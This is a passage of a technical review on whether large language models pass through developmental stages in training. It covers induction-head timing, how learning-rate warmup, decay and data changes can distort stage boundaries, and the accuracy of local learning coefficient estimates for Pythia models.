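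That result extends the consistency in timing beyond induction heads. But it compares each kind of head across model sizes. It does not establish that all the kinds form together within one model, and only that would support a whole-network stage. A name mover head, for example, could form at the same point in every model and still form long after the induction heads.

The heads that perform induction also change after the transition. In Pythia 1B, Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any with those at the end of training. Only a third of the heads found at either checkpoint were induction heads at both. One of the two strongest early heads had weakened to around the threshold, while another that was not an induction head at first had become a strong one. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* describes something similar for indirect object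 identification, where the overall algorithm stayed the same while individual components changed. Researchers who track only particular heads would see several transitions here, but they might see a single early rise if they measured the model's ability to copy.

### Early, abrupt, or everywhere

There is good evidence that induction heads still appear early in training in models above a billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues found them early in their 2.7B and 13B models. They also appear early in Pythia models up to 6.9B, which fit the same relation as much smaller models do. The exact number of training tokens at which they appear depends on the training recipe.

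It is less certain that the transition is abrupt. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had about 40 snapshots within the transition, enough to show a rapid change. Their two largest models had one at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at twice as many steps, so most of the reported window lies between two neighbouring snapshots. These snapshots show only that most of the change took no more than about a doubling or two of training, and it could have been far quicker. Given the earlier finding that many heads can drift gradually while their sum changes sharply, a steep rise in in-context learning also need not come from steep rises in single heads.

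Whether the whole model changes is the hardest of the three questions to answer. The bump in the loss, the only one visible at the time of the study, shows that the change affects predictions broadly. But a small part of the network can have this effect. Text often repeats itself, so a few heads that handle repetition can improve many predictions at once. The Harry Potter comparison suggests that this is mostly what happened.

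Olsson and colleagues raise the alternative that the model learns to combine layers in general. If so, many circuits should start to form in the same short period. Someone could test this by saving a checkpoint every 20 steps or so between steps 200 and 2,000 of a Pythia-like run, and tracking a dozen circuits that combine layers but don't copy. In two of the three models that Xu compared, attention sinks became common only long after induction heads had formed, which counts against a single reorganisation of all attention heads.

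### What happens in the other 98% of training

Olsson and colleagues estimate that the transition ends within the first 1% to 2% of training for large models. Newer models train for much longer. If the transition ended after the same number of tokens in K2-V2, which was pretrained on 12 trillion, it would be over after 0.04% of pretraining. The number of training tokens would then double more than eleven times, and the model might go through several further stages in that time or none.

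The in-context learning score stays flat after the transition, but we can't tell from it whether new mechanisms develop later. The score is the difference between the losses at positions 50 and 500, and both keep falling. Since predictions at position 50 improve throughout training, a constant gap of 0.4 means that predictions at position 500 improve as well, from a lower loss where further gains are presumably harder. New mechanisms may be responsible for those gains. Olsson and colleagues consider their argument about induction heads more solid for the time of the transition than for the end of training.

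The score also doesn't cover everything people mean by in-context learning. They often mean few-shot learning, in which the model must work out a task from a few examples in the prompt and apply it to a new case. According to Aoyama and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) attribute this ability to a different set of heads, called function-vector heads because their output encodes the task the examples demonstrate. If Yin and Steinhardt are right, few-shot learning could develop on a different schedule from copying, and we could not use an early rise in prefix matching to tell when it emerges.

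The timing of the transition is also a weak predictor of the model's final performance. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the batch size from 4 to 512 with the amount of text fixed, induction heads formed after fewer and fewer updates, though the effect faded above 128. But the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse.

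## Separating development from the learning-rate schedule and the data order

Induction heads form early in training, when developers are often still raising the learning rate. Towards the end of a run, developers usually lower the rate, and many change the data at the same time. Each of these changes can bend the curves that researchers use to find stages, even if the model learns nothing new at that moment.

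### How a schedule bends the curves

Many recent training recipes follow a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The learning rate rises over a short warmup, stays constant for most of the run, and then falls, often to zero. Developers also call the decay phase annealing.

During warmup the updates are small, so the model makes little progress per token. The summed learning rate, which adds up the rates of all updates so far, is a rough measure of how far the weights could have moved. If the rate rises in a straight line from zero to its peak over W steps, then after s steps of warmup the sum is

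s² / (2W)

in units of the peak rate, and after warmup it is s − W/2. A transition that needs a fourfold increase in the sum therefore takes only a doubling of tokens during warmup, but close to a fourfold increase much later. Now suppose a score rises steadily with the logarithm of the sum. On a log-token axis, it climbs at a constant speed until warmup ends, slows to two thirds of that speed by twice as many steps, and eventually to about half. A method for finding stages could easily put a boundary at this bend.

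Decay affects the loss in a different way. Each update relies on a gradient from one batch of text, which differs from the true gradient by random noise, and this noise keeps the weights moving around a good solution. For example, take a single weight w with loss w²/2, whose best value is 0. Each update subtracts η × (w + ξ), where η is the learning rate and ξ is noise with variance 1. In the long run the average loss is

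η / (2(2 − η))

or 0.026 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at a rate of 0.01. The weight is centred on the best value in both cases. Lowering the rate removes nine tenths of the remaining loss, although the weight had already found the right place.

The loss also drops in real models when the learning rate decays. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that annealing lowered the loss by a nearly constant 2.45% and left the best training settings unchanged. Diffusion models learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token, so the figure may differ for ordinary language models. If the loss falls by about the same percentage whenever the decay begins, the drop probably doesn't come from the model gaining a particular ability at that time.

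A constant correction may be good enough for the loss but not for internal measures. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes annealing every checkpoint separately, which takes more compute, and comparing each one before and after. In one family of models, a loss term that measures how independent the model's concepts are from each other was 3 to 10 times lower after annealing. The developers also changed several other settings during annealing, so the falling learning rate may not have caused the drop.

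Checkpoints saved before the learning rate decays also understate what a model can do. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models that completed a full schedule on 20 or 40 billion tokens. The checkpoints consistently did worse on general tests and mathematics. A curve through the checkpoints of one long run will therefore be too low until the decay, then rise as though the model had suddenly learned a lot.

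The size of the weights follows the schedule even more directly. Most recipes use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, while the updates make the weights larger. If the updates point in mostly random directions, the squared size of the weights approaches a level proportional to the learning rate divided by the weight decay. It closes about 63% of the gap to that level in 1/(2 × learning rate × weight decay) steps. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained a 1B model with a learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay of 0.033, which gives about 38,000 steps. By this estimate, the weights would grow quickly at first, level off tens of thousands of steps into the run, and begin to shrink when the learning rate fell. This matters for the hidden Markov models fitted to Pythia, because several of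 their 14 inputs measure the size of the weights.

A falling learning rate can make representations settle, just as it can lower the loss. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* tracks how OLMo 2 1B arranges word meanings during the second part of its training, when the learning rate falls to zero. Ai2 ran this part three times from the same checkpoint and averaged the results to make the final model. The checkpoints had dissimilar structures while the rate was high, and the structures converged as it approached zero. Less noise would explain this about as well as a shift from exploration to consolidation, though the models were also learning from new data.

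Changing the data mixture can change the reported training loss before any update to the model's weights. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 per token on code and 2.5 on web text. If the developers raise the share of code from 10% to 30%, the average loss immediately falls from 2.35 to 2.05. Measuring the loss on a fixed set of texts avoids this, but later updates will still shift the model towards whatever the new mixture contains more of.

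### Warmup and induction heads in Pythia

*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that Pythia's warmup lasts 1,430 steps, which is 1% of the run. At 2.1 million tokens per step, warmup ends at 3.0 billion tokens.

The induction-head transition begins well before warmup ends. It starts at about step 390 according to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, and Xu found a strong induction head in Pythia 1B by step 1,000. If the warmup is linear, the learning rate was at 27% of its peak at step 390 and 70% at step 1,000. The end of warmup therefore can't trigger the transition, but the rising learning rate may make it look more abrupt, since the summed learning rate grows 6.6-fold between these two steps while the number of tokens grows 2.6-fold.

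Why the transition ends is less clear. Warmup ends between the public checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so we cannot tell whether the change stopped by itself or slowed because the learning rate stopped rising. The same problem affects other early boundaries. Van der Wal and colleagues' initial learning phase begins at around step 1,000. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* places a "second turning point" in Pythia's preference for correct word forms between 1 and 10 billion tokens, and warmup ends almost exactly in the middle of that range on a log axis. In OLMo 3, which has a different training recipe, the corresponding plateau begins at 10 to 100 billion tokens.

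Pythia's 3.0 billion tokens falls within the window of 2.5 to 5 billion in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, but the comparison is limited because their models followed different schedules. They write that the window doesn't appear to match any scheduled change in learning rate, warmup or weight decay, though the details they give about their models complicate this a little. In their small models, warmup was still under way when the transition began. In the 2.7B and 13B models, the number of tokens per step increased after 2.15 billion tokens, just before the window opens.

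Neither the warmup nor the increase in tokens per step is likely to have caused the transition. The four smaller models in the full-scale series changed in the same window without that increase. The one-layer models had the same warmup as the other small models but formed no induction heads, and Hoogland and colleagues' small transformer formed them at a constant learning rate. Olsson and colleagues also trained all models that shared a dataset on the same examples in the same order, which could have made them change together. But when they trained small models on a different dataset containing only books, the transition developed in the same way.

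Their small models also show the effect of a scheduled change. The developers reduced the weight decay at step 4,750, after about 5 billion tokens, and the loss curves of all the models deviate slightly at that step. A real transition would be unlikely to occur at exactly the same step in models of different depths.

### When the data and the rate change together

OLMo models have a scheduled change late in training that is much larger than the end of warmup. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the first part of OLMo 2 7B's training ends at 3,896 billion tokens, and the midtraining that follows has checkpoints up to 50 billion tokens later. Midtraining uses more text from high-quality sources, and the learning rate falls during it. OLMo 3 adds a third part, long-context training, after pretraining and midtraining. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language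 Acquisition* calls the three parts language acquisition, reasoning acquisition and long-context extension. These names make the planned parts of a training recipe sound like stages discovered in the model's development.

The switch to midtraining affects some measures more than others. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 7B improved quickly during midtraining on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It gained little on HellaSwag and OpenBookQA, two tests of everyday and elementary science knowledge, where its scores had already risen early in pretraining.

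Internal measures also give conflicting results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines eight pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and two from the end of separate midtraining runs of about 51 billion tokens each. It measures reuse, which is how much a model relies on the same components for different examples of a task. On a multiple-choice task about copying colours, reuse was between 0% and 15% for most of pretraining and rose to 30–33% after midtraining. On indirect object identification, it fell from 19–26% to 7%. Both changes happened at the same point in training, but it would be odd to call them one stage when the circuits became more consistent on one task and less consistent on the other.

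The annealing of Covenant-72B, which independent participants trained over the internet, produced an even narrower change. *Covenant-72B* (2026) gives scores before and after an annealing phase of 90 steps and about 14.2 billion tokens, which increased the tokens the model had seen by only 1.3%. Its score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, rose from 62.5 to 67.1, while the other six benchmarks moved by between −0.8 and +0.4 points. The rise in MMLU is nearly vertical on a log-token axis, but its timing depends entirely on when the developers began to anneal.

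The checkpoints can sometimes help separate the effect of the new data from that of the falling learning rate, because the data change at the start of midtraining, whereas the rate falls gradually. If the rate in OLMo 2 7B falls linearly to zero over 50 billion tokens, it has fallen by only a tenth at the checkpoint after 5 billion tokens, and by about half at 26 billion. A jump that is complete at the first of these checkpoints probably comes from the data. A jump near the end could come from the low rate or from the amount of new text the model has seen by then.

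*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) separates the two more directly by midtraining a model for 100 billion tokens at three learning rates. The two higher rates gave worse general scores, and the score on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark fell from 79.7 to 61.7 at the highest rate. In another model, the developers mixed 20% of the earlier pretraining text into the new data, and after 65 billion tokens every group of general benchmarks was within 1.2 points of its starting score. So the learning rate can change a benchmark score by 18 points, while a large change of data may leave no visible boundary in general scores.

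### The same text in a different order

Elgaar and Amiri changed the order of the data but kept the data and the learning-rate schedule the same. They trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens. They used one random order and three that sorted the text from low to high by the age at which people learn its words, by word frequency, or by the variety of its verbs. For a 1B model, they could run only the random and verb-variety orders.

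Elgaar and Amiri fitted one five-state hidden Markov model to the runs of the 14M model with all four data orders. The runs moved through the same states in the same sequence, but spent different amounts of time in each. They spent longer in the second state when the text was sorted by word frequency, and longer in the third with the age and verb orders. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that order affects how long each phase lasts and which text the model sees in it, but does not create new phases.

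This is decent evidence that the sequence doesn't depend on one particular order of text, but weaker evidence that the states are developmental stages. Steady drift would also produce five states, and fitting the runs jointly favors shared states. All the runs also used the same learning-rate schedule, which affects the size of the weights regardless of the text. The schedule can't be the whole explanation, though, because a boundary that depended only on the schedule would occur at the same step for every data order.

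Sorting the text by frequency changed the mix of sources during training as well as the difficulty. It put more text from GitHub and StackExchange early in training, more medical abstracts near the middle, and more general web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri point out that they therefore can't separate the effect of linguistic difficulty from the effect of seeing different kinds of text at different times.

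Order also affected some of the models' final abilities, though most changed little. On a test that compares grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, models trained with the verb order scored about 9 points higher than those trained with the random order on one kind of question, averaged over the five smaller sizes, but there was no benefit at 410M. The frequency order lowered scores by about 14 points on phrases such as "at most".

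The hidden Markov model covered only the 14M runs, so the results provide little evidence about stages above a billion parameters. The other measurements suggest that this kind of ordering matters less as models grow. Late in training with random order, the output layers of models up to 160M came to depend heavily on a few directions, and the models' loss got worse. Elgaar and Amiri attribute this to output layers that are too small for the task. At 410M the orders hardly differed on this measure, and at 1B the differences were again smaller than in the small models. A late "stage" in a small Pythia model could therefore reflect a capacity limit that a larger model doesn't reach. The experiment didn't include a sudden switch of data at a falling learning rate, so it can't show how a large model would react to one.

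### Experiments that separate the causes

The most useful design is to branch from a checkpoint. Researchers make several copies of the model, continue training each on the same text, and lower the learning rate for only some of them. If a boundary between stages appears only in the copies with the lowered rate, then lowering the rate caused it.

Shen and colleagues controlled for the learning-rate schedule, but not the data order, in a 1B model trained from scratch with the OLMo 2 architecture. After warmup, they kept the rate constant up to 200 billion tokens. They started branches at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens and lowered the rate to zero over 5 billion tokens in each. The branches are fairer to compare than ordinary checkpoints because they have all finished their decay. The team then gave every branch the same further training in mathematics, including reinforcement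 learning, which rewards correct answers. Branches with a lower pretraining loss reached higher scores, and the gain from additional reinforcement learning grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

They were studying reinforcement learning and did not look for stages. To find out what the decay does, they would also need branches without it. Their main run continues at a constant learning rate, so it could supply these with almost no extra compute by saving a checkpoint 5 billion tokens, or about 2,400 steps, after each branch point. The comparison would also require the branches and the main run to train on the same text, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they did. Its main text describes annealing on Dolma 3 alone, which made up 30% of the pretraining mix, while its appendix lists the same corpus for annealing and pretraining.

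A similar comparison isolates the effect of new data. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) describes annealing runs of six lengths, from 2.1 to 75 billion tokens, in which about 10% of the examples came from a new domain such as medicine. The scores are differences from a control trained only on the original kind of text, so the effect of the learning-rate decay cancels out if the control has the same decay. The short runs in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* each keep the learning rate constant for 1 billion tokens, and the rate and the share of old text vary separately between runs.

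Researchers could test whether early boundaries depend on the learning-rate schedule by changing the length of the warmup. If they doubled Pythia's warmup to 2,860 steps, a boundary caused by the end of warmup should move from step 1,430 to step 2,860. The induction-head transition should still start near step 390 if it depends on the number of tokens, but near step 550 if it depends on the summed learning rate, because the model would need √2 times as many steps to reach the same sum. Checkpoints about every 50 steps would be enough to distinguish these outcomes.

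Reshuffling the training text tests whether a boundary between stages comes from something the model happened to read at that moment. PolyPythias already does this for small models, with ten seeds per size. For a planned switch of data, the equivalent test is to move the switch earlier or later.

Finally, comparing runs on different horizontal axes can help. Tokens, steps and summed learning rate all increase together in a single run while the loss generally falls, so you can't tell from one run which of them a transition depends on. If several runs have different batch sizes and schedules, the transition should line up best on the axis closest to its cause. The timing of induction heads depends on batch size, and their formation doesn't line up exactly on either tokens or steps. Loss is a good axis for comparing general progress, but only between checkpoints that are all before the learning-rate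 decay or all after it.

The possible causes predict different results:

| What sets the time of the boundary | Warmup twice as long | Branches with and without decay, same text | Text reshuffled, or data switch moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of warmup | Moves to twice the step | No difference | Stays |
| Falling learning rate | Stays | Appears only with decay | Stays |
| New data mixture | Stays | Appears in both | Moves with the switch |
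| A particular run of text | Stays | Appears in both | Moves or disappears |
| Learning that depends on the summed rate | Moves later, by up to 41% | Comes later with decay, or not at all | Stays roughly in place |
| Learning that depends on tokens seen | Stays | Appears in both at the same point | Stays roughly in place |

A real boundary may have several causes, so the results could fall between these rows. For example, a data switch might matter only when the learning rate is low. To test this, researchers would need to train with all four combinations of old or new data and a constant or falling learning rate.

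### Whether data-driven transitions count

As far as ability is concerned, a transition caused by a new data mixture is as much a part of development as any other, because all of a model's knowledge comes from its data. When K2-V2's score on MATH more than doubled during midtraining, the model really did become better at those problems. Induction heads also depend on the data, since they need text that repeats itself. Even a falling learning rate may bring real gains, if the noise at higher rates had kept the model from retaining weak patterns.

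The cause of a transition matters a great deal for the claim that large models in general pass through certain stages, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know when a particular model acquired an ability, perhaps to decide when to test it for safety. If a switch in the training data determines when a transition happens, developers can move the transition by changing when they make the switch, and the number of stages may simply reflect the number of data mixtures. A stage that belongs to the model should reappear, in the same order relative to other changes, under training recipes with different schedules.

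In an intermediate case, new data produce a transition only if the model has already learned enough to use them. Researchers could test for this by introducing the same data at different checkpoints with the same learning rate. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which Pythia 1.4B checkpoints from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 were each trained on the same series of reasoning tasks, with the same batch size, learning rate and compute limit. The last checkpoint reached level 57. The other two both stopped at level 27, although one came from the middle of warmup and the other from long after it. The last checkpoint also needed only about a ninth of the computation that the first needed to complete level 24. These differences must come from the earlier training, because everything afterwards was the same,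 but three checkpoints are too few to show whether the model became ready gradually or at a boundary.

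## Estimating the local learning coefficient at a billion parameters

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of their 3-million-parameter model at plateaus in its local learning coefficient (LLC). Doing the same for a model above a billion parameters requires LLC estimates accurate enough to trust a plateau in the curve. The estimates available at that size seem to follow the broad trend of training, but there is little evidence that they show when particular changes happen.

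### Sampling the weights around a checkpoint

The LLC describes how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the allowed loss gets smaller. Nobody can measure a volume in a billion dimensions directly, so the usual estimator, which Lau and colleagues introduced in 2023, samples weights near the checkpoint instead. It draws weights w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ × L(w) − (γ/2) × |w − w*|²)

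where w* is the checkpoint, L is the loss, n is the number of data samples and β is the inverse temperature. The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the second keeps the samples close to the checkpoint. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

The factor nβ makes steep and gentle directions count equally. Suppose the loss rises by μu²/2 when the weights move a distance u in some direction, so that μ is the curvature. The samples then spread out in that direction with variance 1/(nβμ + γ). This raises their average loss by μ/2 times the variance, and multiplying by nβ gives

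½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

If nβμ is much larger than γ, the result is 1/2 regardless of the curvature, which is what a quadratic direction adds to the LLC.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the samples. It is ordinary gradient descent with a pull back towards the checkpoint and random noise added at every step:

change in w = −(η/2) × [nβ × gradient + γ × (w − w*)] + √η × noise

Here η is the step size, and the gradient comes from one batch of text. Researchers usually run several such chains from the same checkpoint, discard the first steps of each as burn-in, and average the loss over the rest.

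### How the settings bias the result

A large step size η makes the estimate too high. In a direction with total steepness κ = nβμ + γ, the samples should have variance 1/κ, but SGLD gives them variance 1/(κ(1 − ηκ/4)). This is 11% too high when ηκ is 0.4 and double the correct value when ηκ is 2. When ηκ reaches 4, the chain diverges.

The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for the whole model, so the variance in flatter directions approaches its proper value very slowly. If ηκ is 1 in the steepest direction, a direction a thousand times less steep has reached only a tenth of its proper variance after 100 steps. A single chain can therefore overestimate the variance in steep directions while underestimating it in flat ones.

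Preconditioned samplers reduce this problem by giving each weight its own step size. The version based on RMSProp, a common optimizer, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients get larger steps.

Burn-in matters because every chain starts at the checkpoint, where the rise in loss is zero. Ji and colleagues ran plain SGLD on each attention head and feed-forward block of Pythia-1B, with 160 steps per chain. Estimates from the last 60 steps were typically 1.9 times as high as estimates from all 160, although the ranking of the components hardly changed. The loss was still rising during those last 60 steps in 90.5% of cases. Running more chains doesn't fix this, because chains that are all too short can give similar estimates that are all too low.

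The localization strength, γ, has to keep the samples near the checkpoint without dominating the loss. For attention heads, Ji and colleagues used a γ of 0.012, which would let a weight that doesn't affect the loss spread to a standard deviation of about 9. In practice this doesn't restrain the samples, because the noise alone moves such a weight by only about 0.06 in 160 steps. They report that the chains moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions. When γ was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull towards the checkpoint, not the loss.

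A checkpoint from the middle of training also isn't at a minimum of the loss, so nearby samples may have lower loss than the checkpoint. For example, a model with a single weight u and loss (u − b)²/2 has its minimum at b and a true LLC of 1/2. If the checkpoint is at 0, b is 0.2, nβ is 100 and γ is 1, a formula that Ji and colleagues derive for this case gives an estimate of −1.5. A dip in an LLC curve could therefore come from the checkpoint's distance to the minimum.

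### Samplers tested against known answers

No theorem guarantees that SGLD will estimate a neural network's LLC accurately. The existing proofs assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly with distance, and *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that this assumption fails even for deep linear networks. In a two-layer network the loss is a fourth-degree polynomial, so the gradient can grow with the cube of the distance. A chain that moves too far away can then overshoot by more at every step.

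Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested the samplers on deep linear networks, which are among the few models whose exact LLC mathematicians can calculate. They built networks with roughly 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters and set the weights to the most degenerate solutions, those with the lowest LLC. They compared plain SGLD with two versions that adapt their step sizes, based on the RMSProp and Adam optimizers, and with two other samplers that use momentum.

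Every sampler had an average relative error of about zero at some step size, but someone who doesn't know the true coefficient can't tell which step size that is. A significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs also failed numerically at the step sizes where its average error was near zero. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, had less scatter, and more often ranked the networks correctly.

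Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version of SGLD overall because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates rise orders of magnitude above the maximum possible value, half the number of parameters. The Adam version gets worse gradually. They also tried plain SGLD and the RMSProp version on single attention heads of a small transformer trained on the Pile, where the true LLC is unknown. Only the RMSProp version gave consistent curves over training.

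More importantly for finding stages, they also found that each sampler's bias depended on how degenerate the solution was. Plain SGLD underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at less degenerate ones, where the adaptive versions overestimated it. They could make this comparison only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. Since degeneracy changes during training, the bias may change with it, and the estimated curve could bend where the true one doesn't.

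### Temperature and the number of directions that count

A deep linear network has many directions in which its loss is exactly flat, so there is a definite number of directions to count. In a language model the answer depends on the temperature. Adding up the contributions of all quadratic directions gives

estimate = ½ × [sμ₁/(1 + sμ₁) + sμ₂/(1 + sμ₂) + …]

with s = nβ/γ. A direction contributes nearly 1/2 if its curvature is well above 1/s and almost nothing if it is well below. Three directions with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01 give an estimate of 0.75 when s is 1, 1.25 when s is 100 and 1.50 when s is 10,000.

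The estimate levels off as s increases if the spectrum (the list of curvatures) has a gap. For example, three directions of curvature 1, with all others exactly flat, give an estimate of 1.49 when s is 100 and 1.50 at all much higher values. But if there are always more directions with slightly lower curvature, the estimate keeps rising because a higher s counts more of them.

Ji and colleagues found no gap in the spectrum of Pythia-1B. They estimated the spectrum of each component at every checkpoint, using the model's predictions on a bracket-matching task. Near the top of the range they sampled, raising s tenfold made the typical estimate about four times as large. The estimate grew even faster when they extended the calculation to values of s a hundred times higher, so no temperature in this range gives a stable count.

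This could affect the plateaus themselves. Suppose the three curvatures change during training from 100, 1 and 0.01 to 100, 0.1 and 0.1:

| s | Estimate before | Estimate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

For the same change in the model, the estimated LLC falls at one temperature, rises at another and plateaus at the third. Researchers should therefore check that a boundary placed at an LLC plateau is still there at other temperatures before treating it as a property of the model.

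### Pythia up to 6.9 billion parameters

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) produced the largest series of whole-model estimates discussed here, in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They estimated the LLC of Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000, leaving out later ones because the original training runs appeared unstable. They used the RMSProp version of SGLD on text from the Pile, with nβ = 30, γ = 300 and four chains. Each chain had 200 steps for models below a billion parameters and 100 for larger ones. The step size fell from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.000003 for the largest.

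In the models with 160 million or more parameters, the LLC rose smoothly throughout, and Urdshals and colleagues describe no plateaus. However, their first checkpoint comes after 4.2 billion tokens, which is too late to show early stages if large models go through them at token counts similar to those found in other work. The small transformer of Hoogland and colleagues had finished its first four stages by 1.7 billion tokens, and the induction-head transition in Pythia begins at about 0.8 billion. The smooth curve is more informative about the middle of training, where it does not support a few sharply separated stages.

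The absolute values are unrealistic. Urdshals and colleagues obtained estimates in the hundreds for models ranging from millions to billions of parameters, and they list this among the method's serious problems. Their settings make s equal to 0.1, so in the quadratic formula a direction needs a curvature of 10 to make half of its full contribution. The theory recommends β = 1/log n, but they found this too small for stable estimates. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model with the same settings, and hypothesize that the bias doesn't distort the comparison. The three-direction example shows how the bias could distort it.

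### Compressibility as an outside check

To find out whether the estimates measure anything real, Urdshals and colleagues compared them with how much they could compress each model. Computers store weights on a grid of possible values, and a coarser grid takes fewer bits. If the grid has spacing h and the model has d weights, each cell of the grid has volume h^d. For compression to be harmless, such a cell should fit into the region where the loss rises by at most ε, whose volume is roughly ε^λ, where λ is the LLC. Setting the two volumes equal gives

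bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

A model with a higher LLC should therefore need a finer grid of weight values. The team rounded every weight to evenly spaced values and looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over much of training, the number of values needed rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC. After the team excluded some checkpoints that didn't follow the trend, a straight line explained at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98).

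The compression test is a useful check on the estimates because it involves no SGLD chains, temperature or localization. If the estimates were mostly sampling error, they would be unlikely to agree with it so well.

The straight line is weaker evidence than you might think from its R², though. Both quantities rise with training, and almost any two smoothly rising curves look linearly related over a limited range. For example, the logarithm of the step number and its fifth root have no special relationship, but a straight line fits them with an R² of 0.99 between steps 2,000 and 90,000 (if the checkpoints are evenly spaced in log time). Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting compressibility against training step gives curves much like those plotted against the LLC. A stricter test would compare the changes between neighbouring checkpoints to see whether the LLC rises fastest when compressibility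 falls fastest.

The size of the effect also doesn't match the formula. If ε is 0.5 and the LLC of the 6.9B model rises by 300, the formula predicts an increase of less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, which is too small for any measurement to detect. The formula makes the number of bits proportional to the LLC, whereas the fits use the number of grid values, which doubles with every extra bit. Over a narrow range, the two relationships are hard to tell apart.

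Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models gave less clear results. When the team dropped the smaller components of the weight matrices, models with a higher LLC generally tolerated less compression, but for the 6.9B model this relation levelled off late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight mostly gave the expected pattern, but adding the same amount to every weight did not, probably because the weights change in size during training. The results of removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

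### The bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested whether LLC-like measurements follow the development of a known mechanism in Pythia-1B. They used a bracket-matching task with a simple known algorithm, which keeps a list of the open brackets in a string such as ( [ ] ) and closes the latest one first.

The finished model does this only moderately well. When the next token is a closing bracket, its top prediction is correct 59.5% of the time, and most of its errors are new opening brackets, which are often valid too.

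The team identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 components by switching components off and on, without geometric measurements. When they removed the information about open brackets from the components that track it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing equally large random parts of the same components' output left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This makes the circuit a good independent reference, at least for this artificial task.

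To avoid the problems of SGLD, Ji and colleagues stayed within a region where the model's predictions barely changed. They also measured loss as the difference between the altered and original predictions, which makes the checkpoint an exact minimum. Within this region, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. At s = 10,000, the curvatures determined nearly all of the estimate, and the correction for higher-order terms was typically 0.03% of it.

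That complicates the case for the LLC, whose advantage over ordinary curvature was that it could distinguish very flat directions from completely flat ones. In Pythia-1B, the team found almost no sign of this extra information at the temperatures they could check. The full list of curvatures may still be more useful than the trace and the largest eigenvalue, the two summaries that missed most boundaries in the small regression model.

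The team then compared the geometry with each component's causal effect, meaning how much the predictions changed when they switched that component off. The simplest geometric measure is the Fisher trace, the total of a component's curvatures, which determines the LLC estimate when s is small. Changes in the trace between neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in causal effect, largely because of a trend across the whole model. The correlation was still 0.50 when the team replaced each component's effect with the median effect of all components, and 0.26 when they replaced it with the effect of a randomly chosen other component.

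The estimate at s = 1,000,000, which is closer to a true count of constrained directions, was more specific to individual components. Its changes had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in a component's own effect and 0.13 with the median effect. But this held mainly for the 118 components outside the circuit. For the 26 inside it, the correlation was only 0.09.

Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components grow stronger along directions the data already constrain. In a simple case, a component's output is sθ with a fixed amount of noise, where θ is its only weight, currently 1, and s is now the strength of its output. The LLC is 1/2 for any strength, while the effect of setting θ to zero is s²/2. Tripling s therefore multiplies this effect by nine but does not change the LLC, so a circuit can grow rapidly during an LLC plateau.

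The units of distance can also change the apparent trend. From the start of training to step 8,000, the Fisher trace of the first head in the first layer fell from 0.167 to 0.026 when the team measured distances relative to the typical size of the head's weights at the end of training. When the team used the weights' typical size at each checkpoint instead, the trace rose from 0.010 to 0.019. This choice affects an LLC estimate at a fixed temperature, though not the true LLC.

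The SGLD estimates had a similar problem with timing. Over the whole run, they rose with the accuracy of a simple classifier that read the distance to the latest open bracket from the model's internal state, with a median correlation of about 0.7. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation was only about 0.05. The second correlation would need to be high to identify transitions, since two unrelated upward trends could produce the first.

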